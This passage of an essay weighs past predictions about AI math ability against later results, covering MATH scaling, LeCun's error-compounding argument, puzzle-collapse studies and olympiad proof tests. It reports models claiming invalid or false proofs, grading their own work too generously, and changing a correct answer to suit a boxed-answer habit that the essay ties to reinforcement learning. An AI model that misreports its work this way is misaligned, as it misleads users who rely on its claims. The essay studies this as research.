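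It doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing out solutions. Earlier results suggest that the effect of doing so depended on model size. The largest GPT-2 model's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out its solutions.

By 2022, researchers had begun to put worked solutions in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced this method, concludes that it works in "sufficiently large" models, on tasks where size alone had barely raised scores. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) notes that the method brought large gains on multi-step problems, especially in very large models.

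Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had simply memorised the answers. They took 100 problems that the middle-sized model had answered correctly and most consistently, and found none of them in the mathematical web pages it had trained on. They then changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and its accuracy did not clearly fall. The samples were small, but neither check found evidence that memorisation explains the 43-point jump.

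After reading the middle-sized model's solutions to 100 problems, the researchers estimated that 8% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. For the hardest problems, the estimate was 30%.

### From 50% to the end of the benchmark

Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records a score of 69.6% for June 2023, achieved by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Two months later, GPT-4 with a code interpreter reached 84.3%, but the forecasting questions excluded calculators, as the original contests do. Someone with a computer can solve many AIME problems by trying every possible answer.

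In September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 95% on the MATH dataset without such help. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users to predict the record at the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested an IMO gold medallist, who scored 90% and lost marks only through arithmetic slips.

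The best models got so few MATH problems wrong that the test could no longer separate them. The same happened with other tests of this kind. A May 2026 newsletter, listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, declares the classic reasoning benchmarks dead. It advises designers of new ones to give up at least one of four features, all of which MATH had in 2021: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and problems on which human experts still beat the models.

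### Whether the prediction failed or held

The case for "held" is that the forecast concerned only model size. PaLM, with 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, is close to a direct test. The trend line from 2021 gives 10.2% for a model of that size, and PaLM scored 8.8%.

The comparison is inexact because the GPT-2 models had trained on AMPS and on MATH's own practice problems, whereas PaLM saw only a few examples in its prompt. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that training PaLM on the practice problems improved its score significantly. Still, the prediction held as a claim about size alone. A very large general model did poorly, and the big gains came when researchers changed the training text and the way the model produced its answers.

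The argument that the claim failed is based on what people expected to happen. At least one person told the MATH researchers that their dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Anyone who took the estimate of 10³⁵ parameters to mean that language models would be bad at contest problems for many years was proved wrong within 15 months. The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned were also wrong, even though they covered progress from any new method, not just from larger models.

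The call for new algorithms is harder to judge. Minerva learned by the same next-token prediction as GPT-2, with better training text and a simple vote among its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues made a stronger claim in their conclusion, that strong performance would require "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". They had also written that even 40% would be impressive. If 40% counts as strong, this stronger prediction failed, because Minerva passed that score without a breakthrough. If strong means 95%, the prediction holds up better, because o1 owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning.

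These results also give some support to people who expected larger models to do better. With training on mathematical text and majority voting, the smallest Minerva model scored 25.4% and the largest scored 50.3%. Size alone was not enough, but the other improvements would have achieved much less without it.

The estimate for GSM8K held up less well than the one for MATH. PaLM's score on the school problems rose from 33.0% at 62 billion parameters to 56.5% at 540 billion, even without the calculator that Cobbe and colleagues had given their models. If the trend continued, another increase in size of the same proportion would raise the score to 80% at about 4.7 trillion parameters, some 2,000 times fewer than the estimated 10¹⁶. This extrapolation is also naive, and scores usually rise more slowly as they approach 100%, but the original figure was clearly much too high. Majority voting then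 raised PaLM's score to 74.4% and Minerva's to 78.5% with no increase in size.

By December 2023, a model with 1.3 billion parameters had passed 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes how researchers used GPT-3.5, a much more capable OpenAI model, to write a large set of school problems with solutions in the programming language Python. Training on these raised the small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a verifier raised it to 81.5%. The model was over seven million times smaller than the size estimated to be necessary. Because its training problems came from a larger model, the result doesn't show that size never mattered. But Cobbe and colleagues were right that checking several solutions would do more than adding parameters.

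## The claim that errors multiply until long reasoning fails

Cobbe and colleagues used a separate verifier partly because they thought that a model writing one token after another had no way to correct its own mistakes. In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, turned the same worry into a formula. He gives it in the slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at the University of Washington:

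P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and e is the chance that any given token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. LeCun pictured all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. One wrong token puts the model on a branch outside the smaller tree, and everything it writes afterwards continues from that branch. He concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Another slide lists math among the things such models are not good for.

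If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be right 37% of the time. At 500 tokens, or roughly 350 words, the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance halves about every 70 tokens. If e is 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens, so a proof of several pages would still probably be wrong.

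### What the formula assumes

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions. The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that they are never repaired. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", but the conclusion had not changed.

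Tokens differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a direct reply to LeCun, proposes that most errors happen at a small number of key tokens. If only 25 of the 500 tokens are hard, and the model never gets the others wrong, a 1% error rate on the hard ones gives a 78% chance of a correct answer. According to the paper, the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. That may be true of an essay, but it is doubtful for a long calculation, where every new line has digits that must be right.

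Independence matters because clustered errors make fewer answers wrong than the formula predicts. If a model made all its mistakes on a tenth of the problems, it would get the other nine tenths right, however long the answers were.

But the assumption that matters most is that a model never recovers from an error. Suppose it notices and repairs 95% of its errors. An error rate of 1% then leaves only 0.05% uncorrected, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer rises from 0.7% to 78%:

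| Tokens in the answer | No errors caught | 95% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.7% |

As the last row shows, catching 95% of errors only postpones the failure. The model can write 20 times as much before it is just as likely to fail.

Recovery helps much more if a model can return to an old error at any time. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, worked out what happens in that case. Let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after n steps. At each step, a right result goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong one comes right again with probability c. Then:

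sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

As n grows, sₙ approaches c ÷ (c + ε). If ε is 1%, the long-run success rate is about 1% when the chance of recovery per step is 0.01%, 50% when it is 1%, and 95% when it is 19%.

Dziri and colleagues treated c as an upper limit on the chance of recovery and assumed it was far smaller than ε, so they concluded that long reasoning almost always fails. They reasoned that a model working from a wrong intermediate result could reach the right one only by luck. That is fair for a model that never checks its work, but a model that rereads its work can also recover by finding the mistake. The proof covers such a model only if c is still tiny. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether long reasoning must fail, which depends on how often real models recover.

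Miranda proposes testing whether LeCun's formula or one that allows for recovery from errors better fits measured success rates at different lengths, but his post gives no results. He is mainly interested in recovery with help from an outside checker such as Lean, though the same comparison would work for a model that checks itself.

### Longer calculations and logic puzzles

Dziri and colleagues also tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem that they could make as long as they liked. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and other details, such as which pet each person keeps. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the largest total without taking two neighbours. From 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4, because taking the 5 rules out both of the others.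 Dynamic programming, a standard method, solves such problems by building up from shorter lists.

Accuracy was almost perfect on the smallest problems and close to zero on the largest. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and ChatGPT got 55%.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems and many thousands of each of the other kinds. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but still failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step. In one run, which cost $50,000, they kept training it on multiplication long after its scores had stopped improving, but it did no better on the larger problems.

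When the researchers compared the models' written steps with the correct ones, they found that many wrong values came from calculating correctly with earlier wrong values, which is how LeCun expects errors to spread. But when GPT-3 got a four-digit by two-digit product right, its working contained a mistake 82.3% of the time, so a wrong step often did not lead to a wrong answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had memorised answers.

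The measurements were accurate when made, but by 2025 GPT-5 got nearly all products right when it had room to reason. Dziri and colleagues also claimed that writing one token after another creates a difficulty that "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution". That may still be literally true, because GPT-5 had special training in reasoning as well as instructions, but it was wrong as a claim about what step-by-step working could ever achieve. Elsewhere in the paper, they were more careful than LeCun, recommending methods that let a model revise its answers.

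### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used four puzzles to test how long a chain of steps several reasoning models could carry out. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

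A simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles were large enough. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost never with eight. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

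The models wrote less working as they approached the point of collapse, although they mostly had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

In a June 2025 Guardian article, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that language models could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi. He admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but pointed out that people invented computers to do this kind of tedious task reliably.

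The numbers don't fit LeCun's formula well, even though the collapse seems to support it. Marcus reports that the leading models were less than 80% accurate with seven disks, which take 127 moves. If accuracy was close to 80%, a constant error rate per move would predict about 64% with eight disks, but the actual figure was nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got past move 100 without a mistake with ten disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. If each move carried the same risk, adding disks would not make the first mistake come earlier. Slips alone can't explain this, and the models may have given up on careful working when the task looked too long.

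Critics of the Apple paper said that the models had run out of tokens. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens would have fewer than two per move, which is not enough to name a disk and two pegs. But with eight disks it would have about 250 tokens per move, so the limit doesn't explain the failures there.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a test in which models wrote a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks instead of listing the moves. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew the method, which every programming student learns, but not that they could carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues had found that models failed even when given the method. The comment argues more convincingly that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the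 Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a puzzle with far fewer moves may require a search through many possibilities.

The Apple researchers also mistakenly included some versions of River Crossing that have no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes. The version with three pairs can be solved, though, so the models' failures on it still count.

The findings on the smaller puzzles were accurate for models of early 2025. Shojaee and colleagues also suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", which is still undecided. No one seems to have published a rerun of all four puzzles on models from 2026. The closest test is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which was partly a response to the Apple paper. It used a different task, in which the researchers controlled the number of steps. GPT-5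 completed more than 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Under LeCun's formula, a model with a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps without a mistake would have an error rate of about one in 3,000 per step.

### Whether models notice their mistakes

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still claims that "an early local error cannot be rolled back by the model itself". This is true in the strict sense that a model can't delete a token it has already written, but it can write that the last line was wrong and start again from the line before.

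People raised this objection to LeCun's argument almost immediately. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that models sometimes write down a wrong answer in their working and then correct it. The chance of error therefore doesn't always rise with length, although LeCun's argument requires it to.

The same discussion includes an example of a model that failed to correct itself. Another participant had GPT-4 play chess and told it to suggest three legal moves each turn, choose one and check that it was legal. It played well for more than 20 moves. Then it lost track of the board, suggested three illegal moves, chose one of them and declared it legal. Checking a move doesn't help if the model checks it against the same mistaken picture of the board.

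That participant also gave a version of LeCun's argument that doesn't require errors to be independent. A model's text differs slightly from human text at every token, and the differences add up, so a long enough answer will be unlike anything in the training data. The model then has no examples of how to continue sensibly. Someone correctly replied that text can be unusual without being wrong, but recovery should still be hardest where the text is unlike the training data. People seldom publish their mistakes, so a model trained on finished scientific papers has few examples of anyone finding and fixing an error. Reinforcement learning could fill that gap, because it includes attempts in which the model went wrong and recovered.

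*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* supports this idea. The study put errors into the record of a model's earlier steps and measured the model's accuracy on later ones. Ordinary models became much less accurate as the number of errors in the record rose, and larger models were no better at resisting the effect. Recent reasoning models were not affected. Earlier errors therefore made later ones more likely in ordinary models, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow for, but the newer training seems to have fixed the problem.

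Apple's results suggest that recovery is still much less likely on hard problems. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried several wrong solutions before it found the right one. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on a wrong solution early and used the rest of its tokens on that solution. In the equation above, c was large enough to help on the medium puzzles and close to zero on the hardest ones.

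These results are enough to show that the claim by Cobbe and colleagues, that no autoregressive model can correct its own errors, failed.

### Proofs that took hours

In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that an experimental OpenAI model had written multi-page proofs for five of the six IMO problems. It had reasoned for hours in plain text, without tools. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI and gave them 35 points out of 42, the same score as Gemini Deep Think. There were hints that OpenAI's system used several copies of the model working together. If so, its success did not depend on one unbroken chain of reasoning.

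If e were 1%, the chance of writing a correct proof of 3,000 tokens would be about one in ten trillion. Either the models' error rate is much lower than that or they repair most of their errors. The proofs alone don't show which, and LeCun's slides give no value for e. But he had said that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign and had listed math among the models' weaknesses, so the claim failed as a prediction about long mathematical reasoning.

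LeCun could defend the claim by saying that reasoning models are the major redesign he asked for. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023) offers some support for this, since a listener notes there that adding a planner or a chain of thought could solve the problem. If that was his view, the claim covered only models that answer without intermediate steps, and olympiad proofs don't refute it. But the 2024 interview suggests otherwise. In it he expected systems that plan their answers within a few years, and said that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. Reasoning models still write one token after another, and differ from earlier language models mainly in their training.

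A weaker version of the argument holds. If a model has to get every token right the first time, its accuracy falls as the answer gets longer, as in the very long additions that Bie and colleagues tested. Writing out the steps and checking them lets a model manage much longer answers, but the length is still limited if some errors are never caught. A model that used all 64,000 tokens allowed in Apple's tests would have an even chance of success only if it left no more than about one harmful error uncorrected per 92,000 tokens.

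## The early-2025 finding that models could not write olympiad proofs

Four months before language models wrote olympiad proofs in July 2025, the best test available suggested that they could hardly write such proofs. In March, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on that year's USAMO within hours of the problems' release, too soon for any model to have trained on them. None scored above 5%, although leading models were already doing about as well as top students on contests with numerical answers.

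### How the test worked

Each model attempted all six problems four times, and a full set of solutions was worth 42 points. Each model was told in the prompt that human judges would grade its answer, that it should include all the steps, and that stating the result would not be enough.

Each of the four graders had been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each solution independently, at first without knowing which model had written it. The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the researchers wrote their own, with partial credit for real progress. Problem 1, for example, asks for a proof that all the digits of certain numbers are larger than a given bound. A formula for the digits was worth 1 point, rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound 3, the bound itself 2, and finishing the argument 1.

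The researchers later added five more models, whose names they did not fully hide from the graders.

| Model | When tested | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | Later | 12.6 (30%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 10.3 (25%) |
| o3 | Later | 9.1 (22%) |
| o4-mini | Later | 8.0 (19%) |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 (5%) |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | First version | 2.0 (5%) |
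| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First version | 1.8 (4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First version | 1.5 (4%) |
| QwQ-32B | First version | 1.2 (3%) |
| o1-pro | First version | 1.2 (3%) |
| o3-mini | First version | 0.9 (2%) |

The top four models got nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. The other seven models together wrote 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, earned full marks.

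Petrov and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public. But the version they tested has 25 March in its name, five days after the contest, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that the best model released before the contest scored just below 5%. The discrepancy probably matters little for Gemini, because five days is very little time to train a model on new problems. The May version of DeepSeek R1 could more plausibly have been trained on the solutions, which had been online for two months.

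### What was wrong with the proofs

The graders classified the first serious mistake in each failed solution as faulty logic, an unjustified assumption, a wrong approach from the start, or a miscalculation. Faulty logic was the most common. On Problem 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking checked one polynomial, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then claimed to have proved the result for all polynomials. o3-mini often skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial. When Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck, it tended to cite theorems that don't seem to exist.

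Most of the models calculated well without outside help. The original DeepSeek R1 was an exception. On Problem 5, it added the fourth powers of 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 and got 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016. This error led it to rule out a case that works.

Problem 5 also produced the strangest failure. It asks for every positive integer k for which

(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) ÷ (n + 1)

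is a whole number for all positive integers n. The numbers C(n,0) to C(n,n) are row n of Pascal's triangle. For n = 2 the row is 1, 2, 1, so the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1) ÷ 3. That comes to 4/3 when k is 1, 2 when k is 2, 10/3 when k is 3, and 6 when k is 4. All odd values of k fail at this first hurdle, and the right answer is that all even values work.

QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stated this answer correctly but then changed it to 2, writing that the problem "requires a boxed answer" and that the smallest solution is typically expected. The problem has no such requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro once put an entire proof in a box. Petrov and colleagues trace this habit to reinforcement learning, in which developers tell models to box their final answers so that a program can find and score them.

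### Why good answers and bad proofs go together

Suppose the AIME had set a version of Problem 5 that asked how many values of k from 1 to 100 work. A contestant could see from n = 2 that odd values fail, test a few even ones, and guess that the rest work too. The answer, 50, would earn full marks. On the USAMO, the contestant would also have to prove that every even value works for every n, which is nearly all the work. Ruling out the odd values takes two lines. None of the eleven models averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on the problem.

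A model that is good at spotting patterns in small cases can therefore do very well on the AIME but score almost nothing on the USAMO. Training on short answers encourages models to rely on such patterns.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' scores fall on the same problems when the reasoning is marked as well as the final answer. Experts checked the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer to a contest problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% under this stricter marking and o3's by almost 30%, so even o3's right answers mostly came with sound arguments. The gap between AIME and USAMO scores was far larger than 30%, which suggests that much of it came from the USAMO's problems being harder.

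Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) reports that all but two of the models tested got less than 60% of proofs right even at the lowest difficulty level. The true figures may be lower, because a language model did the grading, and when Petrov and colleagues tried language models as graders, they usually scored proofs too high.

### The "I give up" test

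In April 2025, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and his frequent co-author Gary Marcus argued in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that the important finding was that the models "were never able to recognize when they had not solved the problem", rather than their low scores. They pointed out that many professional mathematicians would have to work hard on USAMO problems, so failing at them is no disgrace. The real challenge, they wrote, was to get a model to say "I give up" when it can't find a solution.

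They had good grounds for this. The first version of the USAMO study reported that all the models consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants typically know whether they have succeeded. A later incident also helped their case. An AI researcher accused the study of faking its results and posted a proof of Problem 2 by o3 as evidence. The proof had convinced him, but Davis and Marcus showed that it was invalid.

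Kevin Bryan, an economist, objected that better prompts might have produced better results. Davis and Marcus conceded that this was possible but wanted evidence. They added that students at the USAMO don't need to be told to think hard, and that nobody had yet shown that a prompt could make a model admit failure. They also noted that AlphaProof doesn't have this problem, because a proof checker would reject a false proof.

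Petrov and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than Davis and Marcus. They wrote that "current LLMs" had severe limitations at this level, that substantial advances would be needed, and that people must check any mathematics these models produce. Davis and Marcus wrote about "these kinds of AI" in general, and called the refusal to admit ignorance one of their most dangerous characteristics.

Neither the test nor the models' training gave them much reason to give up. A wrong proof and a blank page both score 0 at the USAMO, and the prompt never mentioned the option of admitting defeat. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a way to change the incentive in training. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect this score from giving it:

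p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always answer, even when it is unlikely to be right.

But some of the models of early 2025 could not have given up at the right moment under such a rule, because they were very bad at judging proofs. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the USAMO solutions and gave it the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading. It gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders had given them 0.9.

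### From 5% to 98% in a year

In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think, a then-unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved Problem 2 of the same USAMO. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates the problem medium to hard. The eleven models in the March study and its updates had averaged less than a tenth of a point on it. The solutions were public by then and Google reported the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test on new problems.

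Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested six publicly available models on the new problems from the IMO in July. MathArena is the group's project for testing models on contests as soon as the problems come out. The researchers gave the models more help than in March by having each one write 32 proofs of a problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Graders marked only the winning proof.

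GPT-5, which came out a few weeks after the contest, averaged 16.0 points out of 42, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3. None of the other models tested scored above 7. A bronze medal required 19. The May version of DeepSeek R1, which had the highest score on the USAMO, scored 2.9, so some of its earlier success may have come from earlier exposure to those problems. Google's and OpenAI's experimental systems scored 35 on the same contest problems.

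One of the graders looked through some of the discarded proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. Epoch AI also mentions a UCLA professor's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach a gold-medal score with a suitable program around it and no extra training. Nobody had independently verified this. If the claim is right, the public models of 2025 could often find a proof, but not reliably on the first attempt.

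Balunovic and colleagues saw fewer boxed proofs than in March and fewer invented theorems from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The claim that the models of March 2025 could not write olympiad proofs was therefore true when it was made but later became outdated. The graders were careful, the problems were new, and the same group's IMO results show that public models were still weak four months later.

MathArena stopped grading the 2025 USAMO in June, according to Epoch AI, but it went on to grade models' proofs for the 2026 contest. Three language models graded the proofs first, and people then reviewed every solution. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, or about 41 points out of 42. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, after the contest, but its release date can't explain the general improvement, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February and scored 47.0%, well above the best result of 2025.

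Models made similar progress in other contests. MathArena entered models in the 2025 Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, and the official jury marked their proofs. A DeepSeek model, working with a program that had it check and revise its proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO under a standard that gave no points to a proof missing an essential step. The researchers organised the grading themselves, though three past IMO medallists reviewed it.

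The general claim that language models cannot write olympiad proofs has turned out to be false, but Petrov and colleagues did not make that claim. Their forecast that "substantial advances" would be necessary is too vague to score, since they didn't say what would count as substantial.

### Whether models now admit failure

The first exceptions to the pattern that Davis and Marcus described came from o3. When Petrov and colleagues added it to their study, two of its four attempts at Problem 2 stated that it could not give a rigorous proof. In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues counted 114 solutions with a statement of failure among more than 1,700 wrong ones, and o3 wrote all but five of the 114. It contributed 892 solutions to the whole corpus, so at least 12% of its wrong solutions included such a statement.

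An OpenAI researcher said that the company's experimental model knew it did not have the right answer to Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, the only problem it failed to solve. Epoch AI considers this plausible because models had become decent at judging contest proofs.

The old behaviour persisted on harder mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025) tested models on research-level problems, some of them unsolved. The models almost always gave a definite answer anyway, although users strongly prefer an admission of failure to a convincing mistake. The errors were hard to find because a model would typically include a single false claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier. Sometimes several models took the same shortcut, so comparing their answers gave a false impression of agreement. *QED* (April 2026) still found models writing phrases like "clearly, X holds" at the hardest step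 of a proof instead of proving it, while they proved routine facts in great detail.

Another way to test this is to ask a model to prove a false statement. *BrokenMath* (2025) did so with altered contest theorems and found that models were more likely to go along with a false statement when they struggled with the original problem. MathArena's version, BrokenArXiv, uses results from the abstracts of recent research papers, changed to make them false, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it says the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

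| Model | USAMO 2026 | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 9.2% |

This test is harsher than the one Davis and Marcus had in mind, because the request implies that the statement is true, and a model may accept the user's premise. Still, any proof a model gives of a false statement must be wrong.

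Models that write better proofs generally did better on the false statements too, but the two abilities are distinct. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs and still claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points higher on the USAMO but was almost twice as good at resisting false statements.

Poor judgement of proofs is also a less convincing explanation than it was for o3-mini. When GPT-5.4 graded the 2026 USAMO proofs, it gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same totals as the human reviewers did, and scored its own proofs only 0.6 percentage points higher than they did. Research mathematics is harder to judge, but a model this good at finding gaps in proofs should have caught more of its own. Its training may have given it too little incentive to report them.

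If the prediction that language models will not admit failure means that none ever would, it was wrong, because o3 sometimes did so in 2025 and GPT-5.5 usually did in 2026. It still accurately described how most models behaved in May 2026, when *Beyond Benchmarks* reported these scores. Even GPT-5.5 claimed to have proved 28% of the false statements.

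## Olympiad results from 2024 to 2026 against the forecasts

The systems that scored 35 points at the IMO of July 2025 also settled a well-known bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a forum post from February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, had put the chance at 16% or more. Even Yudkowsky thought an AI might well fail to win gold, and at least one researcher at OpenAI still doubted it would two months before the contest.

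### The forecasts and their conditions

Christiano and Yudkowsky took most of the terms of their bet from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contestants' time limits. They left out the challenge's requirement that the AI be open source, which Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle".

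Christiano, who had been to the IMO, first thought gold was more than five years away. He thought it more likely after looking at past problems and the scores that had won medals. Gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, so the required score varies from year to year, and sometimes four solved problems are enough. Problems 1 and 4 are often easy. Christiano also expected software to manage most geometry problems and several standard kinds of equations and inequalities. With four attempts, an AI might get one lucky year. He put the chance of a silver or bronze medal at about 20%, but the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years at only 4%.

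He was thinking mainly of automated theorem provers, which search for formal proofs. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, he later explained in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money betting market about the same bet. These problems involve counting and arranging things, and standard methods seldom solve them.

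The Manifold market stood at 45% at one point in 2025, before the result. A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, covered only the 2025 contest and banned internet access. It stood at 52% at one point, and its traders mention prices of up to 70%. One trader was puzzled by this confidence, and another cited the USAMO study in which leading models had scored under 5%. A third replied that the best systems for proofs seemed to be systems like AlphaProof, not language models.

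Markets that used real money gave lower odds. Just before the result, according to The Decoder, prediction markets put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 below 20%, under slightly stricter criteria that may explain much of the gap. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* required verification from the IMO Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets. Another question, whose trades appear on the tracking site Struct, would pay out only if the Grand Challenge or a similar prize, the AIMO, declared a winner. A trader on Manifold guessed that the money markets were really betting on an open-source AI.

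The 284 people who had made forecasts on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) at that point gave a median of 2026 and put half of the probability between 2025 and 2028.

People inside OpenAI were no more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, who led the work, recalls that when he joined the company, he thought gold in 2025 was really unlikely. About two months before the contest, his teammate Noam Brown offered a colleague a bet. The colleague said he would gladly take two-to-one odds against the model, implying that he put its chance below a third, but decided that betting against his own company's team would be bad for morale.

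In June 2025, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, discussed a plan for an AI olympiad on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*). AIs would get the same problems, time and judges as the contestants. Fridman hoped it would happen at the next IMO. "It won't happen this IMO," Tao answered. "The performance is not good enough in the time period." The Decoder later reported this as a claim that IMO-level problems were too difficult for AI to solve in real time, which is broader than Tao's remark about that year's contest.

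Tao gave two reasons for doubting that language models could handle long proofs. The first was that errors compound over many steps, as in LeCun's argument. The second was that a proof in English needs a human marker, and nobody could hire enough markers for the billions of attempts that reinforcement learning might use.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

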